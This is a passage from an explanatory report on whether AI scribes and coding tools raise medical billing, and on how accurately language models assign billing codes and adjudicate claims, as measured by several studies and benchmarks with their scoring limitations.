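Trilliant Health thinks the increase most likely reflects past undercoding by doctors, and Oakes, one of its researchers, told TechTarget that the systematic increase "probably suggests" this. But a tool that regularly coded visits too high would also cause a systematic increase. The company considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated systems. However, a shared product could produce the same error in all of those systems without a conspiracy, just as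 one misread rule affects every customer of a billing program.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these physicians, 698 adopted a scribe and 867 did not. They compared the change in adopters' billing with the change in their colleagues' billing over the same weeks. A new rule or busy season that affected both groups equally would not affect the result.

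They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare's fee schedule assigns to each service. After adopting a scribe, physicians billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the comparison predicted and saw 0.80 more patients, which UCSF reports as increases of 5.8 and 2.8 percent. Roughly half of the extra billing came from additional visits, and most of the rest came from a rise of 0.04 RVUs per visit. At Medicare's 2025 prices, that rise is worth about $1.30 a visit, and the total weekly increase is worth $3,044 per physician a year.

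The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also covers only outpatient visits at one academic health system, so it cannot test the insurers' claims about hospital stays. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, an account of a pilot in a non-academic health system, describes a similar trend there and cites two analyses at academic centres that found modest increases in RVUs.

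The denial rate for scribe users' claims did not rise relative to the rate for their colleagues' claims. Nabla treats this as a sign that the higher codes were justified, but the evidence is weak because a false code can pass insurers' checks as easily as a true one. Holmgren and colleagues instead call for research into whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

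### What independent bodies concluded

GAO, which has no money at stake in this dispute, concluded in its July 2026 briefing that the tools' accuracy may be difficult to verify and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. The tools could raise spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than people do. The briefing also cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

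The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, was much firmer. Its report *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that AI used by providers is "increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending." The report came out of a private workshop in January with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, told Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers had all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity.

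That agreement is some evidence that coding has become more intensive, since hospitals have little to gain by conceding this. But it doesn't show that the codes were false. The institute writes that AI coding would raise costs "even if accurate."

The report adds little independent measurement and relies on what participants said, BCBSA's research and a case study of customers of Suki, a scribe company. In one hospital system there, level 4 visits by returning patients rose 7 percent and level 5 visits rose 5 percent, which brought in an extra $1,004 per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the UCSF researchers used Medicare prices and private insurers often pay more. The higher figure also comes from a company's own marketing. As late as October, Bruce (2026) reported the Suki figure in *AI scribes,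 billing tools drive up healthcare costs*.

A forecast by the consulting firm PwC has similar limits. PwC expects medical costs for employer plans to rise 9 percent in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). AJMC (2026) reports that providers' use of AI to increase revenue ranked first among the causes. PwC based its report on surveys and interviews with actuaries at 27 health plans. These actuaries see claims before outsiders do, but they work for the companies that pay those claims.

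### What chart audits would settle

Claims data cannot separate the three readings, but a well-designed chart audit could help a great deal. Suppose auditors randomly select 1,000 births from before a hospital started using a coding tool and 1,000 from afterwards. The hospital coded anaemia in 40 of the first group and 120 of the second. Reviewers who don't know the billed codes or the dates then read all 2,000 charts and apply the same written criteria.

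If they find about 120 real cases in each group, the hospital used to miss two-thirds of them and the tool fixed this. If they find about 40 in each, most of the new codes are false. If they find more cases in the second group, that would support the hospitals' argument that patients have become sicker. The Blue Cross insurer's audit could not have distinguished all these possibilities, because auditors who check only the billed diagnoses cannot find the ones coders missed.

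For each real case, the reviewers would also record how staff responded. If a woman received iron and follow-up tests, the code describes care she needed. If a nurse only repeated one routine blood test, the code may be permitted even though the woman's care hardly changed.

To find out how much of the change was due to AI, the auditors would need similar charts from hospitals without the tool. They would also need the software's records of which codes it suggested and which ones people accepted. Nobody has published an audit of this kind.

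AI scribes also complicate audits because they write the notes that auditors would rely on. Dai and colleagues recommend randomly checking signed notes against the audio recordings, and Trilliant Health argues that insurers could use the recordings to verify claims. These checks are possible only if the scribe keeps the recordings, and some do not.

Payers also cannot use an audit to decide what to pay for codes that follow the rules but reflect little extra care. Participants at the Peterson workshop generally supported changing prices to address this. One proposal in the report is to adjust payments for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly becomes more intensive. Without a chart review, though, that would also penalise a practice that had just stopped undercoding.

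## How accurately do language models assign billing codes?

To judge whether a tool's extra codes are errors, we need to know how accurately the model behind it codes. The first large test, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), found poor results. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues collected the codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year, gave several language models the standard description of each one, and asked for the code. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, returning exactly the right code for 33.9 percent of 15,950 diagnosis codes (ICD-10) and 49.8 percent of 3,673 procedure codes (CPT). Google's Gemini Pro got 4.8 and 11.4 percent right, and Meta's Llama 2 got less than 3 percent right on either set.

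This test measured recall of codes and did not involve a patient or a clinical note. It also gave every code equal weight, so a code that the hospitals used nine times a year counted as much as one they used 100,000 times. Two physicians then graded a smaller sample in which common codes were more likely to appear. In that sample, GPT-4 gave the right code or an equivalent one for 78 percent of the diagnosis codes and 83.5 percent of the procedure codes. The physicians agreed only moderately on which codes were equivalent.

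Soroush and colleagues concluded that the models were unfit for coding without more research. Since then, developers have released much stronger models, and researchers have let models look codes up instead of generating them from memory. Most later tests also start from a patient's record, which is a different and harder task than recalling a code from its description.

### How researchers score a set of codes

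A chart usually needs several codes, so an answer can be partly right. Suppose the correct procedure codes for the woman with the painful knee are a level 4 visit, an ordinary joint injection and a 12-lead ECG. A model returns codes for the level 4 visit, the ECG, an ultrasound-guided injection and a heart rhythm strip.

| Measure | Meaning | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the model's codes that are right | 2 of 4, or 50% |
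| Recall | Share of the right codes that the model found | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 57% |
| Exact match | Whether the whole set is right | No |

None of these measures reflects how much money a mistake involves. An edit would remove the rhythm strip, but the guided injection would pass and Medicare would overpay for it. F1 weights the two mistakes equally. It also can't distinguish a model that always errs towards the more expensive code from one that always errs towards the cheaper one.

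Exact match also gives no credit for a code that is nearly right. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) criticises it for ignoring how diagnosis codes are related, so that a code for the wrong type of diabetes scores no better than one for a broken wrist. Nassar, Lin and colleagues at the software company Oracle defend exact match in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), because payers decide claims code by code and can deny or reduce one that is nearly right. Partial credit is useful to someone improving a model, but a billing office needs to know how many claims it can send without changes.

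### Human coders disagree too

These scores compare the model's answers with reference answers from people. Nassar and colleagues had an expert recode 117 outpatient visits that a professional coder had already coded for billing. The expert chose the same visit level for only 52 of them. A model that matched the billing coder on every visit level would therefore have scored 44 percent against the expert.

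Other measurements of human accuracy vary widely. The health department's inspector general, cited by Nassar and colleagues, found the wrong code on 42 percent of Medicare claims for visits in 2010. In a 2001 study of interventional radiology, only 82 percent of cases were coded correctly at first, and the wrong codes tended to be too low. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) compared surgeons at Leipzig University Hospital in Germany with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 operations for meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The surgeons coded 69 percent correctly, and the model, given the official code catalogue, coded between 71 and 83 percent correctly, depending on its set-up.

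People and models can also make different kinds of error. Younan, Doan and colleagues (2026) studied ear and skull-base surgery at UCSF in *Large Language Models Improve Operative Note Coding Accuracy and Financial Outcomes*. All 61 human errors involved a missing or incorrect code, whereas the model sometimes omitted codes and sometimes wrongly added them. The UCSF Innovation Center projects that the human undercoding costs a group of five surgeons $145,178 a year. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to want the software, but payers would want to know how much the model's extra codes cost.

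Taking reference answers from old bills can also make accuracy scores misleading. Many researchers use MIMIC, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. According to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, its notes come from intensive care but its codes cover the patient's whole stay, so a model may be marked wrong for missing a diagnosis that isn't in the notes. A model trained on a hospital's past bills can earn a high score by repeating the hospital's mistakes.

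### What changes when the model can look codes up

After its 2024 test, Mount Sinai tried a lookup method, described in *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*. Researchers gave nine models the doctors' notes from 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. A search program then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records and showed how often each diagnosis occurred. The model saw these results before choosing its final code.

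Emergency physicians and two other AI systems rated the results as good as or better than the codes people had assigned. AJMC (2025) reports that with the lookup step, small open models did nearly as well as large commercial ones. This makes sense if much of the earlier failure came from codes the models hadn't memorized, since small models memorize fewer. But the database came from past records, so models that use it could also repeat past coding habits.

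*Large language models as medical code selectors* reports a similar test with primary-care codes, in which 28 of 33 models scored above 80 percent on F1. The models matched 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese to codes, choosing from likely candidates that a search engine had already found. They did not have to read a chart and identify the conditions in it.

A language model may need more than a code list to assign billing codes accurately. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 reports of meningioma operations and varied what else it received. An answer counted as correct only if it covered the main operation and every applicable extra, such as nerve monitoring.

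| What GPT-5 received with the report | Correct reports | Invented or misapplied codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 44 | 105 |
| The official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Example phrases from 50 other reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Written rules for the commonest codes | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the number of invented or misapplied codes but did not increase the number of correct reports. (The article lists 66 wrongly coded reports in each of the first two rows, which cannot be right if 44 of 100 were correct.) The 662-page catalogue describes the codes but gives little help in choosing between them. The rules did help with that choice, but someone at the hospital had to write them for this one type of operation. The 86 percent score on meningiomas is therefore weak evidence of how accurately GPT-5 would code hip replacements, which would need another set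 of rules.

### Tests on surgical notes

The widest gap in accuracy between procedure and diagnosis codes came in a test on hand surgery charts. According to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), researchers in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* gave 90 charts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini. The models got 91.5 percent of the procedure codes right but 23.9 percent of the diagnosis codes. The most common diagnosis error was leaving out the side of the body or getting it wrong.

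Part of this gap comes from the code sets. The charts covered three operations, so there were few procedure codes to choose from. The CPT code for a carpal tunnel release is also the same for either hand, because the side goes in a modifier. ICD-10 has separate diagnosis codes for carpal tunnel syndrome on the right side, the left side, both sides and an unspecified side. A model that identified the condition but not the side could therefore get the procedure code right and the diagnosis code wrong. A prompt that stressed the side improved the diagnosis score, apparently to 40 percent, while four general prompting styles made no meaningful difference. All three models were already old when the study appeared.

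Operations that need several codes are harder for models to code. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) summarises a July 2026 study in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open*. Two surgeons and two billing specialists agreed on the right codes for 120 operation reports, 40 at each level of complexity. An answer counted as correct only if it had every code and no extras.

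| Coder | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| Outside professional coders | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ProCode, a specialised tool | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The scoring explains some of the steep fall from left to right. A model that had a 70 percent chance of getting each code right and never added extra codes would get 70 percent of one-code reports fully right, 34 percent of three-code reports and 24 percent of four-code reports, even if the codes in the longer reports were no harder. GPT-5 fell further than that on the most complex group, so those reports were probably harder as well.

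The professional coders scored only 42.5 percent for similar reasons. They had one attempt, could not ask the surgeon questions, and had to match another group's consensus on every code. The score measures how often two groups of experts produced identical lists, and most of the remaining answers may have been partly right.

ProCode's lead is large, but six of the study's eight authors are affiliated with the company that sells the tool. The company had trained it on about 55,000 operation reports, and the test reports came from the company's own data, so the tool may have learned local coding habits that the outside coders did not know. Later that month, an article in HIT Consultant (2026) listed the study as "empirical validation" of the company's platform. The result may still be correct, but a hospital considering the tool should first test it on its own reports.

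The researchers also did not score modifiers. A tool could omit modifier 25 from the woman's claim and get a perfect score, but the payer could still refuse her visit charge.

*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* covers somewhat newer models on orthopaedic notes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1 of 65.9 percent against surgeons' codes, Gemini 3 Pro 62.1 percent and GPT-5.2 56.8 percent. No model invented a code, a clear improvement on 2023. The models handled single-code procedures consistently but often scored below 40 percent on complex ones. Only 28 notes had usable reference codes, so another sample could easily change the ranking. Gemini gave the same answer on all three attempts more often than Claude did, despite being less accurate, so a repeated answer is poor evidence that the code is correct.

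A model can improve on some existing records without being very accurate. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery* tested how well 14 models sorted 800 real operation notes into 74 types of procedure. The models' labels were consistently better than those an administrator had assigned.

### The latest scores on hospital charts

The most current comparison is *MedCode* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. It uses the records of 2,755 hospital stays. Two certified coders independently assigned the diagnosis codes for each stay and then settled their differences. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of the 109 models listed, at 63.57 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.80 percent.

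The best score was 55.92 percent in February (Krishnan, 2026, *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works*) and has since risen by almost eight points. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 49.80 percent, well below Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 48.49 percent, below the older GPT-5.1 at 52.73 percent. A hospital that updates the model in its coding tool could make its coding worse without noticing.

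The table omits several of the strongest current models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, Grok 4.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the other studies in this section tested them either, so their accuracy at assigning billing codes is unknown. Their general ability is not a reliable guide to that accuracy, given the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Vals AI found that most errors were diagnoses the models missed completely. The best models did poorly even when it scored only the broad category of each code. A lookup step can't fully fix these omissions, because a model has to identify a condition before it can search for the code. Nearly all the models did worse on secondary diagnoses, which decide the complication tier of a hospital stay, than on the main one. The models were fairly good at coding diabetes, high blood pressure and acute kidney failure, and much weaker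 on mental health and on codes for a patient's circumstances. By contrast, GPT-5.1 scored 88 percent on a companion test of writing clinical notes, where the task is mainly to organise what people said.

The 63.57 percent score seems to measure the share of the coders' codes that the model found, not the share of charts it coded perfectly. Vals AI mentions no penalty for extra codes in its description of the method, so the score may be of little use for judging overcoding, the insurers' main complaint. The human coders could use a professional lookup program, while the models worked from the records and a prompt. Vals AI also does not publish how often its two coders disagreed at first, which would show how high a score a model could reasonably reach.

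### Choosing the level of an office visit

Choosing a visit level takes more judgement than memory because there are only a few codes. A coder rates the patient's problems, the information the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three reach it. The woman's visit reaches level 4 on problems and risk, so it qualifies even if the doctor reviewed almost no other information.

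Oracle's system, ProFees, divides this work into steps. It uses one prompt to have a language model identify the type of visit and another to have it rate the three elements, guided by three similar visits that the expert has already coded. Further prompts have the model check each rating against a list of common mistakes. The system does the rating three times and takes the majority answer. An ordinary rule-based program then applies the two-out-of-three rule to turn the ratings into a code.

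On 99 test visits, ProFees was 36.85 percentage points more accurate than a commercial rule-based product and 4.73 points more accurate than the best single prompt. Both ProFees and the single prompts ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Nassar and colleagues published only these differences, not the underlying scores, so readers can't tell what share of visits ProFees coded correctly.

The system's advantage over a single prompt was about five visits, and almost all of it depended on the coded examples. Without them, the system was only 0.73 points ahead. Some of the examples came from the test set, although the researchers always removed the visit being coded. The model may therefore have learned preferences of this expert that another coder might not share. The researchers report that the overall pattern held on the visits where the expert and the billing coder had agreed. Oracle's staff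 ran the test. The system assigns only one code per visit and no modifiers.

### Why GPT-5 scored 11, 58 and 90 percent

A study of radiology bills at University Hospital Essen in Germany shows how much a model's score depends on the test. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the hospital's reports and the codes its staff had billed under the German fee schedule for private patients, then compared it with larger general models.

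| Test reports | Hospital's own model: F1 | All codes right | GPT-5 with code definitions: F1 | All codes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set (50,126) | 88.6% | 85.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Varied sample (500) | 70.3% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Same sample without local surcharges (350) | 74.2% | 46.3% | 89.5% | 87.4% |

The hospital's own model did best on the full set because most radiology reports are routine. Its F1 fell from 88.6 percent on that set to 70.3 percent on the sample of 500, which excluded reports containing only standard wording for a normal result. An office that wants to automate most of its work might reasonably use the first figure, but the second is a better guide to how the model handles reports that need thought.

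GPT-5 scored 11 percent on the 500 reports when it had to recall the German codes. With the official definitions and two worked examples, it scored 58 percent. The remaining errors came largely from the hospital's surcharges, which staff add under local administrative rules that the reports do not mention. When the researchers removed the surcharge codes and the 150 reports dominated by them, GPT-5 scored almost 90 percent.

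The hospital's model had learned those rules from past bills. On the reports without surcharges, its precision was only 65 percent, probably because it kept adding surcharge codes that now counted as errors. On the 500 reports, it had a higher F1 score than GPT-5 but got the complete set of codes right less often.

Tests with fewer possible answers also produce higher scores. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* describes a model whose score fell from 0.709 to 0.527 when it had to choose among all 15,761 codes. Another reported score, 91 percent, came from a test with only seven broad categories. According to HCC Buddy's *An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories* (2026), the scoring also gave credit for predicting sepsis when the patient had a urinary tract infection, even though the two diagnoses lead to very different payments.

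### Restricting a model to valid codes

Language models write text in small units called tokens, and a five-digit procedure code usually takes more than one. One wrong token can produce the code for a different procedure or a code that doesn't exist. In *CPTCoder*, Wang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 365 procedure codes its own token, so the model picks a whole code instead of spelling it out. While the model is answering, the software blocks everything except those codes, the separators between them and the signal to stop. The system therefore cannot output a nonexistent code, though it can still choose the wrong one.

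To estimate the confidence of each code, the software takes several possible lists from the model and weights them by their probability. Suppose three lists have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A code that appears in the first and third gets a confidence of 0.7, and one that appears only in the second gets 0.3. If the two must not appear together under the rules in the CPT manual, the software removes the less likely one. A human coder sees the rest in order of confidence and makes the final choice.

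The researchers tested CPTCoder on a deliberately difficult set of MIMIC reports, 88 percent of which needed a combination of codes that the model had not met in training. It scored an F1 of 61 percent, against 49 percent for the same base model with ordinary training. On 298 reports from another hospital, CPTCoder scored 51 percent and the ordinarily trained model 46 percent. Open models without any training for the task scored from almost zero to 11 percent. MIMIC's data-use rules prevented the researchers from sending the reports to commercial models.

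Giving each code its own token, with the other features unchanged, cut the share of wrong codes among the model's predictions from 37 to 24 percent. Many of the wrong codes it eliminated shared at least two digits with a correct one.

Rare codes remain a serious weakness. The 61 percent score pools every code the model assigned, so common procedures dominate it. Wang and colleagues also calculated F1 separately for each code and took the average, which gives a rare operation as much weight as a routine scan. By that measure, the model scored only 20 percent.

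Even with this restriction, the system can assign a valid code that is wrong, as with the ultrasound-guided injection that never took place. If a report describes a procedure that the 365 codes don't cover, the system can't assign the right code until someone adds it.

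## Can language models carry a case through to the right payment?

Even when the codes are correct, the payer still has to apply its payment rules, and the result of one rule often decides which rule comes next. Suppose the claim for the man with pneumonia lists low blood sodium as a secondary diagnosis, and he went from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility. To price his stay, a language model would have to use the right year's rules, check whether an exclusion stops the low sodium from counting, choose the DRG tier, calculate the payment, and reduce it if the transfer rule applies.

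A model might correctly answer a separate question about each step and still get the payment wrong by skipping a step or taking two in the wrong order. An early mistake also causes errors in later steps. If the model overlooks an exclusion, it chooses the wrong tier and then does correct arithmetic with the wrong weight.

### Grouping hospital stays from the rule tables

Pitkäranta tested both abilities on the rules of the Nordic countries' NordDRG system. The main table lists the rules in the order the grouper must try them, and each row gives the conditions for one DRG. Other tables give the properties of every diagnosis and procedure code, the secondary diagnoses that count as complications, and the principal diagnoses that cancel them. A model often has to combine several tables to tell whether a single row applies.

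In August 2025, Pitkäranta gave 11 models the tables and two official manuals and told them not to search the web. Thirteen tasks concerned individual rules. For example, the models had to list every Finnish DRG connected with removing an appendix, find the procedure codes that lead to a particular DRG, and determine whether bacterial pneumonia counts as a complication for a patient whose principal diagnosis is a fungal lung infection (it does). In each of the other 13 tasks, the models received a complete patient case and had to name both the DRG and the row of the main table that produced it.

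| Model | Single-rule tasks right (of 13) | Complete cases right (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 13 | 7 |
| o3 | 12 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13 | 0 |
| Six others | 1 to 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.1 answered every question about the rules but failed every complete case. The strict scoring exaggerates that failure because it counts an answer as wrong when it names the right DRG but the wrong row, which Pitkäranta says happened often. In those cases the hospital would have received the right payment, but an auditor checking the reason for it would have looked up the wrong rule. Pitkäranta does not say how many such cases there were, so the share of payments that would have been right is unknown.

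The sample of 13 cases is also very small. A model that solves 7 of them could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 25 to 81 percent, and GPT-5 Thinking solved only one more case than o3. But the failures do not look random, because all 11 models failed the same five cases.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. But a payer has little reason to use any language model for this job. Ordinary grouper software already does it deterministically and can record the row it used. A model that could interpret the tables correctly would be more useful for explaining a DRG to a hospital or for checking a proposed change to the rules.

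### From single rules to a payment

Many insurance claims have no equivalent of a grouper, because someone has to read the claim file and judge whether the policy covers what happened. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan and Nanjing universities in China, tests this kind of adjudication from the first rule to the final sum. It contains 3,780 claims, of which 1,265 are for motor insurance, 1,250 for property, 627 for critical illness and 638 for medical costs.

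To build it, claims experts and language models broke policy terms and insurance law into small rules, each true or false for a given claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then invented evidence for each rule and combined the pieces into claim files. The experts wrote formulas that turn the true and false answers into three broader judgements, which the researchers call modules: whether the contract and the claimant are eligible, whether an insured event caused the loss, and whether the policy covers the loss after exclusions. The insurer pays only if all three hold, and another formula gives the amount.

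The researchers published one worked example, a medical claim for treatment during the policy's waiting period, when the insurer normally pays nothing. The policy makes an exception for accidents, and this was one, so the waiting period does not block the claim. One of the policy's exclusions also fits the facts, but an exception to that exclusion applies, so the insurer has to pay.

The bill is 24,000 yuan. Of this, 2,000 yuan is for items that the policy does not cover, and the patient has already recovered 10,000 yuan from other sources, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

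payment = 0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan

If the patient has only 6,500 yuan left under the policy's limit, the insurer owes 6,500. But a model that misses either exception will calculate a payment of zero, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The researchers tested six models, asking each question in a separate request. For each rule, a model received the claim file and the text of that rule. In other requests, it received the file without the rule texts and had to judge each module and decide whether the insurer should pay. If it decided that the insurer should pay, the researchers asked for the amount in a final request.

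| | Single rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Payment decision right | Decision and amount both right | Payment decision right, medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 26.4% | 76.6% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% | 65.1% |
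| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 26.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |

A coin toss would get the yes-or-no payment decision right half the time, so 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The models differ more on the amounts. Kimi K2.6 narrowly made the best payment decisions, but it got both the decision and the amount right for only 64 percent of claims, compared with 73 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even these scores overstate how well the models calculate payments, because a model that correctly refuses a claim automatically gets the right amount, zero.

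All six models made their worst payment decisions on medical claims. A medical claim involves about 17 rules on average and a motor claim about 25, so the number of rules does not explain this. The researchers do not offer a reason. A health insurer that relied on the overall scores would probably get worse results than it expected.

Four claims experts judged a sample of about a tenth of the case families (each an original claim with its altered versions) without seeing the reference answers. They made the right payment decision 96.8 percent of the time and reached the right amount 96.3 percent of the time. The comparison with the models favours the experts, who had the rule texts and the calculation rules throughout. The models had to decide whether to pay without the rule texts, which a payer would normally give its software, so some of their wrong decisions may come from not knowing a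 rule rather than from failing to combine the rules.

### Why 95 percent accuracy leaves most claims with an error

GPT-5.6 Sol judged more than 95 percent of the single rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 37 percent of claims. Most of this gap is simple multiplication, as with the surgical reports that needed several codes. The benchmark contains 86,656 rule judgements for 3,780 claims, or about 23 per claim. If each judgement has a 95.48 percent chance of being right, and a mistake on one rule makes a mistake on another no more likely, the chance of getting all 23 right is:

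0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

The observed figure was 0.37. A model would need to get each rule right about 99.5 percent of the time to get every rule right in 90 percent of such claims.

The same calculation is far off for a weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It judged 87.13 percent of single rules correctly, so the calculation predicts that it would get every rule right in about 4 percent of claims (0.8713²³ ≈ 0.04), but it did so in 27 percent. The calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across claims, and DeepSeek's were more clustered. A model that makes 100 mistakes over 100 claims gets no claim fully right if each claim has one mistake, but gets 90 fully right if ten claims have ten mistakes each. DeepSeek misjudged one property rule in 77 percent of the claims where the rule arose, so its mistakes were concentrated in property insurance and more of the other claims had none.

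Average scores on single rules can therefore rank models in the wrong order for an insurer that needs whole claims handled without a mistake. Qwen3.5-27B judged 91.5 percent of single rules correctly, well ahead of DeepSeek, but it got every rule right in only 15 percent of claims, a smaller share than DeepSeek.

The experts' results are even odder. They judged 93.99 percent of single rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but reportedly got every rule right in 92.46 percent of claims. For both figures to be correct, all their mistakes would have to be in fewer than 8 percent of claims. If those claims were of average length, the experts would have got about 80 percent of the rules in them wrong, which is hard to believe of people who decided nearly 97 percent of claims correctly. The researchers may have calculated the experts' whole-claim score differently from the models', so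 the payment decisions are safer to compare.

### How a right payment can hide a wrong judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol made the right payment decision for 80 percent of claims, but in three out of five of those it had misjudged at least one rule. Kimi K2.6, which made the most accurate payment decisions, had misjudged at least one rule in more than four out of five of the claims it decided correctly.

This can happen because all three modules must hold before the insurer pays. Suppose a patient's policy has lapsed, and a model also wrongly applies an exclusion to her treatment. It refuses the claim, which is the correct result. If it makes the same mistake for a patient whose policy is valid, it refuses a claim that the insurer owes. A tester who checked only the first patient's result would miss the mistake.

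Arithmetic can hide mistakes in the same way. In the worked example, the insurer subtracts the 10,000 yuan from other sources before it applies the half rate. A model that subtracted the money afterwards would calculate 5,000 + 12,000 − 10,000, which also comes to 7,000 yuan. If the bill were 14,000 yuan and everything else stayed the same, only 2,000 yuan would remain after the two subtractions, so the insurer would owe 1,000. The model that subtracts too late would get 7,000 − 10,000, a negative number, and conclude that the insurer owes nothing.

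The benchmark cannot show how a model reached a particular payment decision. The models judged the rules and decided the payment in separate requests, and the second request did not include their earlier answers. A wrong answer about a rule therefore could not affect the decision, and a model may have judged the rule differently the second time. Accuracy on the rules was fairly loosely linked to accuracy on the payment. GPT-5.6 Sol's payment decision was right 86 percent of the time when it had judged every rule correctly and 76 percent of the time when it had misjudged at least one. The link might be much stronger in a system that makes a model work through the rules before deciding.

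All six models did worst on the second module, which covers whether an insured event caused the loss, getting 70 to 76 percent right. But when GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged that module, its payment decision was wrong in 42 percent of claims, compared with 63 percent when it misjudged eligibility. A developer who fixed only the most frequent mistakes would therefore leave some of the most harmful ones in place.

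### What happens when one fact changes

The researchers also made 3,405 pairs of claims that differ in the facts behind one rule but share the same unrelated evidence. In the worked example, if the accident were changed to an ordinary illness, the exception to the waiting period would no longer apply and the payment would fall from 7,000 yuan to zero. A model that had memorised typical outcomes, or that skimmed the file, might miss the difference.

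GPT-5.6 Sol judged a changed rule correctly in both versions 84 percent of the time, but a changed module only 68 percent of the time. The six models each got between 29 and 40 percent of the necessary changes wrong even when they had judged the module correctly in the original claim.

In 9 to 19 percent of the pairs where a model judged all the changed rules correctly and calculated the original amount correctly, it still got the amount for the altered claim wrong. Sometimes the model failed to change the amount, and sometimes it changed an amount that should have stayed the same.

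They also looked at pairs in which the payment stayed the same and the model got it right both times, but the result of at least one module should have changed. In 27 to 68 percent of these pairs, depending on the model, it had misjudged such a module in at least one version. There were only 111 to 147 such pairs per model, and the correct payment in all of them was zero in both versions, because a claim with a failed module pays nothing. The result is evidence that models can correctly refuse a claim despite misjudging a module, but it does not show how often they make such mistakes when they correctly award money.

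Several features of the benchmark limit what a US payer can learn from it. The researchers acknowledge that the claim files are invented and tidy, whereas real ones have missing pages and contradictory statements. The claims do not involve US procedure codes, claim edits or DRGs. The full list of rules and formulas is proprietary, so outsiders can check the worked example but not the other reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also wrote the claims, which might have given it an advantage. But when the researchers had a DeepSeek model write a second set of claims, no model's score on payment decisions changed by more than 1.1 percentage points for any type of insurance.

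The test also leaves out the strongest current models. It includes no Claude model and no version of GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best software can now do.

### Exceptions to exceptions

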